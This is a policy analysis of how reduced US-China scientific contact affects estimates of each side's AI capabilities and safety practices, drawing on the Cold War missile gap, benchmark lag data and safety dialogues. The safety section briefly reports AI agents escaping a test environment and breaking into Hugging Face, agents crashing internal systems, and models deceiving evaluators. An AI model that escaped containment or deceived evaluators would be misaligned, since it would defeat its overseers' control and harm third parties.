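The last row is for a planner who accepts a 5% risk that the laboratory is further along than he has prepared for. That requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations above the best estimate. Without contact, he prepares for a laboratory 1.8 months more advanced than he would with contact, although the laboratory is equally capable in both cases.

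Contact reduces an analyst's uncertainty about China's capabilities, but it can also raise her estimate of them. If Chinese researchers truthfully tell her about a breakthrough she hadn't heard of, she will rightly be more worried than before.

### When contacts mislead

The benefit depends on what the contacts say. In the example, the analyst gives conversation 55% of the weight, so if the Chinese researchers exaggerate their progress by 6 months, the best estimate rises by 3.3 months. The planner then adds his 3.7 months and on average prepares for a laboratory 7 months ahead of the real one, a worse result than he would have had with no contact.

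Concealment is more dangerous. If the researchers understate their progress by 6 months, the planner's best estimate is 3.3 months too low, and the margin barely covers the error. The risk of an unpleasant surprise rises from the 5% the planner assumes to about 44%.

Contacts may also repeat what is already public, perhaps because they have read the same papers as the analyst. If she treats their view as independent evidence, she will think her error is 2.2 months when it is about 3.5, slightly larger than if she had talked to nobody. The risk she puts at 5% is then about 15%.

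An analyst who knows her contacts may be unreliable can give them less weight. If she allows for a bias of about 6 months in either direction, her conversations with them reduce her uncertainty only from 3.3 months to 3.0.

Seeing something in person can mislead in the same way. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives an example in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on Cold War estimates. In July 1955 American air attachés watched 28 new long-range bombers fly past at a Moscow air show. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many, and by 1956 the official estimate was that they could have 500 within four or five years. CIA economists later got a more accurate estimate from the tail numbers in photographs of the planes, which showed that the factory was building them in batches of five instead of ten.

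### The missile gap

The same agencies then made a larger mistake about missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962. Kaplan says there was no solid evidence for this figure, and that the Air Force had essentially taken its old forecast of 500 bombers and replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs".

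A once-classified CIA history in Bird and Bird compares the forecasts the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast of the number of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Yet the agencies had measured the missile itself quite well from a distance, and a panel of outside experts got its weight and warhead size right. The agencies didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of this first model, which was bulky and used a fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long. The CIA history calls this the main flaw in the forecast.

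The lack of contact contributed to the mistake. Foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and the secret police might punish citizens who spoke to them. American analysts therefore had little information with which to check the boasts of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He claimed in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact.

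But the agencies also had contrary evidence. The panel had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by August it had seen only 15. It concluded that the Soviets were not in a hurry. The agencies accepted this but still assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy a missile they kept testing.

They also interpreted largely the same evidence differently. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, while the director of the CIA forecast 400 and the Army and Navy forecast 200. All were far too high, but the highest figure came from the service with the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, and the lowest from the two that competed with it for money. More information would not necessarily have ended the disagreement, since the Air Force still dissented in September 1961, after satellite photographs had convinced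 everyone else that the forecasts were too high.

Satellites did most to correct the error. U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test sites but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Three months later, the first successful Corona satellite mission brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. According to the CIA history, his word alone was not enough. By September the satellites had covered enough of the country for US agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

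Scientists who met their Soviet colleagues hardly feature in this account. The nearest equivalents are émigrés and people who returned to the West after working on Soviet rockets. They helped analysts understand the early programme but, like a researcher today who left Beijing ten years ago, knew little about current work. A Soviet engineer could perhaps have explained why the first ICBM made a poor weapon, but proving that there were no launchers elsewhere in the country required photographs of all the likely sites.

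The missile gap also shows that the size of an estimated gap can depend heavily on which case planners prepare for. In 1959 the US defence secretary told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no gap, explaining that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. This is like moving from the 95th percentile towards the best estimate in the worked example, which can remove most of a gap without any new evidence about the rival.

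In response to the Soviet missile and Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959, it was ahead. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a draft talking paper, argues that bad estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It points to the real surge in Soviet rocketry in 1957 and to public comparisons between what the Soviets might build and what the United States had planned. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if every forecast had been accurate.

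The case is weak evidence for a spiral of secrecy. Stalin had brought back strict peacetime security after the Second World War, long before the missile gap, and Khrushchev had his own reason to hide the facts, which would have exposed his bluff.

### The DeepSeek surprise

The missile gap was an overestimate of Soviet missile strength, but in January 2025 many Americans found that they had underestimated a Chinese company. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. By the end of the month, R1 had shaken stock markets and led to calls for the United States to innovate faster. The National reported at the time that the main shock was the cost. DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 in two months for $6 million, compared with $60 million for Meta's Llama and more than $600 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

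Most of what surprised people was already public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, to 24 December 2024, four weeks before R1. DeepSeek let anyone download V3. The $6 million figure comes from the V3 technical report, which put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's May 2024 paper on its previous model, V2, had also described the main design features that made V3 cheap.

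So investors and politicians missed the model's ability and published cost because they weren't paying attention. They could have learned about V3 without contacts in Hangzhou, by reading the report or asking an American specialist who had. Many of those specialists may not have been surprised at all.

Lack of access made the rest of the cost hard to judge, because the report didn't include what DeepSeek had spent on failed runs, salaries and chips. So newspapers that compared the $6 million with an American company's total spending on a model were comparing different things. Someone who knew DeepSeek's engineers might have had a rough idea of the total, though a careful employee would not have revealed it.

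Contact can also help researchers notice which papers matter. An American researcher who hears from a former classmate that everyone in Beijing is talking about DeepSeek's V3 has a reason to read its report before the hundred others that appeared that week. But a decade of heavy joint publication didn't prevent the surprise over DeepSeek. Much of that contact was probably with universities, whereas most of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

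R1 also didn't put China ahead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, R1 scores 139.3. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129.8, and o3-mini, which OpenAI released 11 days after R1, scores 141.0. People who had ignored Chinese models in December had underestimated them, but anyone who concluded in January that China had overtaken the United States was overestimating a rival, as Americans did during the missile-gap scare.

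### Measuring the gap without contact

By 2026 several organisations were measuring the gap regularly, and they needed little or no help from Chinese researchers. Epoch AI compares models from many developers on its index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, as CAISI (2026) reports, and a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

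| Source | Comparison | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking skills | About 4 months |
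| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |

The second row doesn't compare China with the US directly, since American companies also release open-weight models and some Chinese models are closed. The other rows agree fairly well, putting the leading Chinese models four to eight months behind, depending on the model and the skill. AISI also found that the gap in hacking skills, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed, although it warns that Chinese companies may not match the latest American jump as quickly.

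Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how analysts define the gap. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The gap is 8 months if analysts count from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and 4 months if they count from the May model, which it doesn't match. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting a smooth line through each country's scores instead, which gives a gap of 6 months in this example.

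Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. According to Global Times (2026), that figure comes from Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The percentage means very little, because only the difference in points between two ratings matters. If the American model had 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and by the usual formula users would prefer its answer 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing anyone's preferences. Users also tend to ask everyday questions, which leading models from both countries answer well.

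On harder tasks the difference is large. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

Independent tests also correct what developers say about themselves. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests suggested it was level with models eight months old. DeepSeek's figures needn't be false, since CAISI got the same score on a test it used as a check. But V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two that aren't fully public. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai likewise said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude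 Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the same rewriting test.

Some readers may distrust CAISI's results because it belongs to a government that competes with China, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores. The British institute reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking skills on its shorter tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The two institutes work together, so this is weaker confirmation than a fully independent result. In July 2026 they jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before its planned open-weight release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They found it far behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

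CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters and ran the model on its own servers, but it still relied on information that Z.ai had chosen to share. The model scored 5% to 10% lower on maths tests until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published. If a company doesn't publish such details, outsiders will underestimate its model unless they work them out or someone tells them.

Contact adds very little when testing is good. In the worked example, the public evidence had an error of 4 months. If good tests reduce that error to 1 month, the planner's margin is 1.6 months without contact and 1.5 months with it.

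### What the tests miss

Tests compare models by release date, which may not reflect when laboratories developed them. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released 8 months earlier. If the American company kept its model private for 4 months and the Chinese company kept its own private for 1, the laboratories are 11 months apart. If those delays were reversed, the gap would be 5 months. People at the two companies know these dates, but outsiders can't learn them by testing the released models.

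The computing power used to train a model is also hard to judge from the finished model. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show the chips inside it or the model a company is training on them. How confidently outsiders can estimate training compute depends more on the developer's openness than on its nationality. Epoch AI labels its estimates for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 "confident" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", and it has no estimate for most of Anthropic's and Google's models. It is also confident about OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but not about Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max.

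Failed projects leave even less evidence. When a new Soviet missile exploded at its test site in October 1960, American analysts knew almost at once that something unusual had happened, but they took months to work out what, partly because Moscow said that the commander killed in the explosion had died in an air crash. A failed AI training run causes no deaths or disruption to air traffic that would alert outsiders. A rival may hear about it only from an engineer who was there, and may otherwise assume that the idea worked.

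Intentions are the hardest thing to discover. The CIA's forecast for 1961 went wrong because of a decision that few people in the Soviet Union can have known about. A similar question today is whether a Chinese company means to build the most capable model it can or a cheaper one for factories and phones. Its published models are only weak evidence of what it will do next. Ordinary researchers may not know either, so more conference visits would help less than contact with the founders and senior engineers who make the decision, whose travel Chinese officials have restricted.

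### How well can China judge American laboratories?

Chinese analysts can't test the leading American models as thoroughly as American analysts can test Chinese models, because the Chinese analysts depend on whatever access the American developer allows. However, China has the advantage in personal contact.

If the worked example's original figures describe the Chinese side and the one-month error describes the American side, losing contact adds 1.8 months to the Chinese planner's margin and less than 0.1 months to the American planner's. The numbers are invented, but the Chinese planner's margin should still grow more as long as Chinese companies publish their models and American ones don't. That would change if Chinese companies stopped publishing, because American analysts would have to rely more on personal contacts, and they have far fewer of those in China.

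Chinese experts seem to have the basic picture right. Chen Jing, of a research institute in Beijing, told Global Times in November 2026 that the United States has the advantage in advanced chips, foundation models and capital, while China benefits from its large market, its industry and its range of uses for AI. That fits the test results. But this is only one expert's comment in a state newspaper, and it doesn't say how large he thinks the American lead is. A Chinese official could agree with it whether he privately believed American laboratories were three months ahead or two years ahead.

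## Does less contact hide how each side handles AI safety?

Losing contact probably hides more about safety than about capabilities, because outsiders can test what a released model does but can't see most of what its developer did to make it safe. Lost contact is only part of the problem, since companies also hide much of this work from rivals and the public in their own country.

### What a released model doesn't reveal

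A developer's safety practices are how it tests, contains and monitors its models and decides whether to release them. Outsiders can measure some of the results. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, evaluates leading models on its own risk-monitoring platform. Its report for early 2026, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

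Good results don't show that a developer has good practices. Suppose two companies each release a model that refuses 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack. One company tested an early version, found it too helpful, and delayed the release by two months to retrain it. The other ran no tests and trained its model on a competitor's answers, which happened to include many refusals. Only the company that tested is likely to notice if its next model is more dangerous.

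Some decisions leave outsiders nothing to test. If a company shelves a model because it seems too dangerous, outsiders can't download it. If its staff stop a runaway AI agent before it reaches anyone else's computers, there is no outside victim to report it. An engineer who was there could tell a friend at another laboratory, though a confidentiality agreement may forbid it.

Easy contact doesn't guarantee openness. Anthropic and OpenAI are both in San Francisco, and their employees can meet whenever they like, but the companies only "nearly agreed" earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*).

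### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine American, Chinese and European AI developers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts graded each developer using public documents and a survey of the companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company looks for and how it will respond to them. The three Chinese companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have not. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D, and DeepSeek got a D-. But xAI also got a D and the French company Mistral got a D-, so nationality doesn't fully explain the difference.

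These grades depend heavily on what the companies disclose. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. The panel had little way of knowing whether either of them tests its models carefully in private.

Published frameworks can mislead too, because companies change them. The index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese analyst who relied on the older documents would overestimate how readily these companies would pause. Conditional pledges also make it more important for the two sides to understand each other, since a company that will pause only if its rivals do needs to know whether they have.

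Chinese regulators can see more than the public can. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file documents before launch. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also covers models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but this guidance doesn't bind companies.

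The US government has less formal access. A June 2026 executive order began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, but the process is voluntary, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

| | US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Published by five leading developers | Not published by Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai |
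| Safety tests of particular models | Reports for some major releases | Results for a small minority of releases |
| Government checks before launch | Voluntary | Security assessments and filings for some public services |
| Serious incidents | No general federal duty to inform the public | Duty to inform the authorities, but not the public |

American companies have recently disclosed more about incidents than the law requires. OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville doubts that a Chinese company would be as open. He notes that Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

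Colville still found some admissions in Chinese companies' technical papers, including cases where agents crashed a company's internal systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* points to the share-listing prospectuses of Z.ai and MiniMax as a new way to see how Chinese developers describe their safety work.

### Do Chinese developers neglect safety?

The figures that seem to support this view mostly measure how rarely companies publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies.

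Concordia AI's numbers look much better. Five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results with at least one release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The two findings are compatible because Concordia AI counts developers and SemiAnalysis counts releases. If a company releases a model in 20 versions and publishes tests only for the largest, Concordia AI counts it as a developer that reports safety results, while SemiAnalysis finds results for 5% of its releases.

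How much an observer can infer when a developer publishes no test results depends on how often developers in that country publish them. Suppose half of all developers test a model before release, and one in ten of those that test publishes the results. If a developer publishes nothing, there is still a 47% chance that it tested (0.45 divided by 0.95), barely below the 50% that an observer would have assumed anyway. If nine in ten of those that test publish, the chance falls to 9% (0.05 divided by 0.55). An American who assumes that Chinese companies publish as readily as the leading American ones do will therefore be far too quick to conclude that a Chinese company that published nothing did not test. Someone who has worked at a Chinese laboratory would know how readily companies there publish.

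There is direct evidence of some safety work in China. DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Outsiders can't check this claim, and SemiAnalysis didn't count general claims like it. Stronger evidence comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published a plan for managing severe risks along with test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Concordia AI also found that Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025. That is a large increase for ten months, although monthly counts can jump around conference deadlines.

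Chinese developers do some safety work, but they have not shown that they do as much as the leading American companies. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released an advanced text model with published tests for all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers reported the following year that none of the Chinese signatories had kept its commitments. DeepSeek was also missing from a second round of voluntary commitments within China.

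Conversations offer clues that documents don't about why Chinese companies publish so little. Visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai came away with the impression that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Several people there argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese companies with less computing power for safety tests. That may be true, but they also have an obvious interest in getting the restrictions lifted.

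ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, whose author used to live in Beijing, gives a different reason. It describes talented people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found few paid posts outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. An American who had read only the published papers might mistake the shortage of independent safety researchers for a lack of interest.

### Is American safety talk a way to slow China?

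Many Chinese commentators suspect that AI safety is being used to hold China back. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

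American officials and experts have given the Chinese side reasons for suspicion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Former US officials have recommended safety talks partly to gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends combining narrow talks with "maximum pressure" through export controls because he expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith.

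But the record doesn't fit a single plan to slow China down. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former US official says the Biden administration pressed Beijing to discuss AI safety, and the Trump administration then began by dismissing the subject. A government that saw safety mainly as a weapon against China would have had little reason to drop it. In September Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, which is almost the opposite of the Chinese suspicion that the US uses safety to hold China back.

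American companies have also accepted disadvantages that a pure tactic wouldn't require. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed the company and didn't slow DeepSeek. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI laboratories with continuing access to training, which would burden his own company too.

Self-interest may still influence what American companies say about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match how their companies behaved or what they lobbied for. The American companies that say they could support a pause also insist that China join. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American companies are worried about AI and also want to keep their lead.

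Americans can make a similar mistake about Chinese objections. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in its podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, the foreign ministry's reply to Amodei is little evidence of how China would deal with a dangerous model.

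Most of the evidence that people hold these mistaken beliefs comes from officials and commentators, who may not represent researchers. A survey could have researchers in each country estimate how many of the other country's leading developers publish safety tests, then compare their estimates with counts like Concordia AI's. Checking whether researchers with colleagues in the other country give more accurate estimates would show more directly whether contact makes a difference.

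### Expert channels that remain open

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since 2023, with meetings in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

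These meetings reveal more about what scientists fear than about what companies do. A professor can explain why she thinks loss of control is a serious risk, but she may never have seen a company decide whether to release a model. Still, prominent Chinese scientists signed the statements, which helps correct the belief that only Americans worry about such risks.

Another Track II dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has covered AI and national security since 2019. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, wants the two countries to focus on narrow topics such as safety testing methods, shared terminology and communication about incidents. She warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*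 (2026).

Experts from both countries also write documents together. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that managing AI risk had become a global issue. The citation shows that the report reaches people who advise on Chinese policy, but not that it changed their minds. The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute included Russell and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

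It is unclear how much the travel limits have affected these channels. Venice and Shanghai suit Chinese participants who can't easily get an American visa, but some, especially company founders and leading engineers, may still need their government's permission to go to Venice. Organisers usually publish who signed a statement but not who declined an invitation. Outsiders can't tell whether a founder is absent because of officials, company lawyers or a scheduling conflict.

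Meetings in China avoid that problem for the Chinese side. In July 2026 Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, took part in a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai alongside Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, though some may have spoken by video.

### Which safety topics can rivals discuss?

Some safety work is hard to discuss without helping a rival build better models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in four areas of research would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

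| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A shared definition of an AI incident | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build more capable models |
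| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking abilities | Testers may reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification usually means checking a claim a developer has already made, so it doesn't have to reveal anything new about how to build a model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations carry more risk because testers look for the best performance they can get from a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

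The dangers vary within each area. Joint work on tests for false or biased content would reveal little, while a joint test of hacking abilities could expose weaknesses in a country's computer networks. Verification tools can also fail if one side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

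These judgments rest on argument and historical examples, not on a count of leaks from past cooperation. None of the authors was based at a Chinese institution, so the study may miss dangers that matter more to Beijing. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which has a stake in cooperation because it runs IDAIS.

The safest topics also tend to reveal the least about safety practices. If both countries adopt the same template for safety frameworks, an outsider can learn that a Chinese company tests its models for hacking abilities, but not how hard its staff tried to get the models to show them. Judging that would require details of testing methods that Bucknall and colleagues consider risky to share. How much either government should worry about that risk is part of the security case for limiting contact.

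### Missile defence and the Pugwash meetings

The best historical case of scientists changing a rival's beliefs about safety comes from missile defence. From 1957 the Pugwash Conferences brought together American, Soviet and other scientists to discuss nuclear weapons. In the 1960s Soviet leaders saw shooting down incoming missiles as a harmless way to protect people. Many American scientists thought missile defences would make both countries less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964.

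Soviet leaders were slow to accept this argument. When US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same case to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it. But in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contact between scientists helped bring about this change. Soviet participants such as the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov had access to senior officials and could relay the argument to them. He also argues that the Soviet system gave few outsiders such access, but that those who had it could change policy by persuading a leader.

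There are other good explanations for the treaty. The Soviet Union's system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly. The United States had also begun to plan its own defences, so Soviet leaders had reason to fear a costly race against a richer country. Those pressures might have produced a treaty even if the scientists had never met. The Soviet position changed after both the American plans and years of meetings, so we can't tell from the timing which caused it. Perhaps the meetings mattered mainly because they helped Soviet officials understand the case for limits before limits began to suit them.

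Soviet scientists could have read the argument against missile defence without going to Udaipur, but meeting in person let them challenge it and find out whether the Americans believed it. Many of those Americans were also arguing against missile defence at home, which made it harder to dismiss their case as a trick to leave Moscow undefended. A Chinese researcher who suspects that American safety talk is a tactic might likewise be persuaded by getting to know people who press their own companies to slow down.

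### The official dialogue

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not formally discuss its risks for two years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that officials met in September to discuss a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two presidents then agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's state visit. On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such exchanges could reveal more than any conference,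 since Chinese regulators can inspect material that companies don't publish. But officials can't fully replace researchers. In Geneva the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Asia Society notes that no single American institution clearly controls model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem. If one government describes how its companies test for hacking abilities, the other will need people who have run such tests to judge whether the method would find anything.

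## How strong is the security case for limiting contact?

The case for limiting contact is strongest for joint work with institutions that do military research, especially on weapons and materials. In AI, the published cases show that American researchers worked with such institutions, but not that the Chinese military gained much from it. Experts disagree about how far limits should go. Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, published in November 2026, includes both people who want American science to be more open to China and people who want it more closed.

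### The American case

Supporters of limits worry most about know-how that passes between partners without appearing in their papers. One of their main examples is a Duke University laboratory that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" in 2006, a device that deflected microwaves to hide an object. *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research, says a Chinese doctoral student suggested working with a laboratory in China, and Duke's staff agreed. By 2009 he had published joint work with the Chinese laboratory. He allegedly also passed on research that Duke had not published, and the university lost patents and licence income. In 2018 Chinese state media reported mass production of similar materials for stealth, which the committee thinks China probably uses on fighter jets.

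Working with a trustworthy partner doesn't remove the risk, because the Chinese state can pressure him. The committee cites the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. It also cites a circular in which several Chinese ministries urge scholars abroad to take part-time posts in Chinese laboratories, use foreign equipment to develop technology for China, and file Chinese patents for discoveries they make overseas. Most of the documents on the committee's list encourage people rather than compel them. But an American professor usually can't tell whether officials have asked her co-author for anything, or whether he could refuse.

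Supporters also say that China shares less research than it receives. The committee notes that China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, while Chinese researchers can read most of what American universities publish. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence official, said in a discussion published by the National Academies that scientific cooperation should depend on transparency and reciprocity. She rejected the idea that the United States needs China to work on global problems, but she did not want to end all collaboration.

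Universities often reply that their joint work is fundamental research, which they intend to publish anyway. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *From Ph.D. to PLA* argues that the label only makes such research easier to exploit. That may be true, but a Chinese weapons laboratory can read a paper by two Americans as easily as a joint one, so the argument counts against publishing as much as against co-authorship.

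### Beijing's version

Chinese officials reason in much the same way. They have reportedly limited travel partly because they fear leaks of confidential information and the loss of skilled people to foreign companies.

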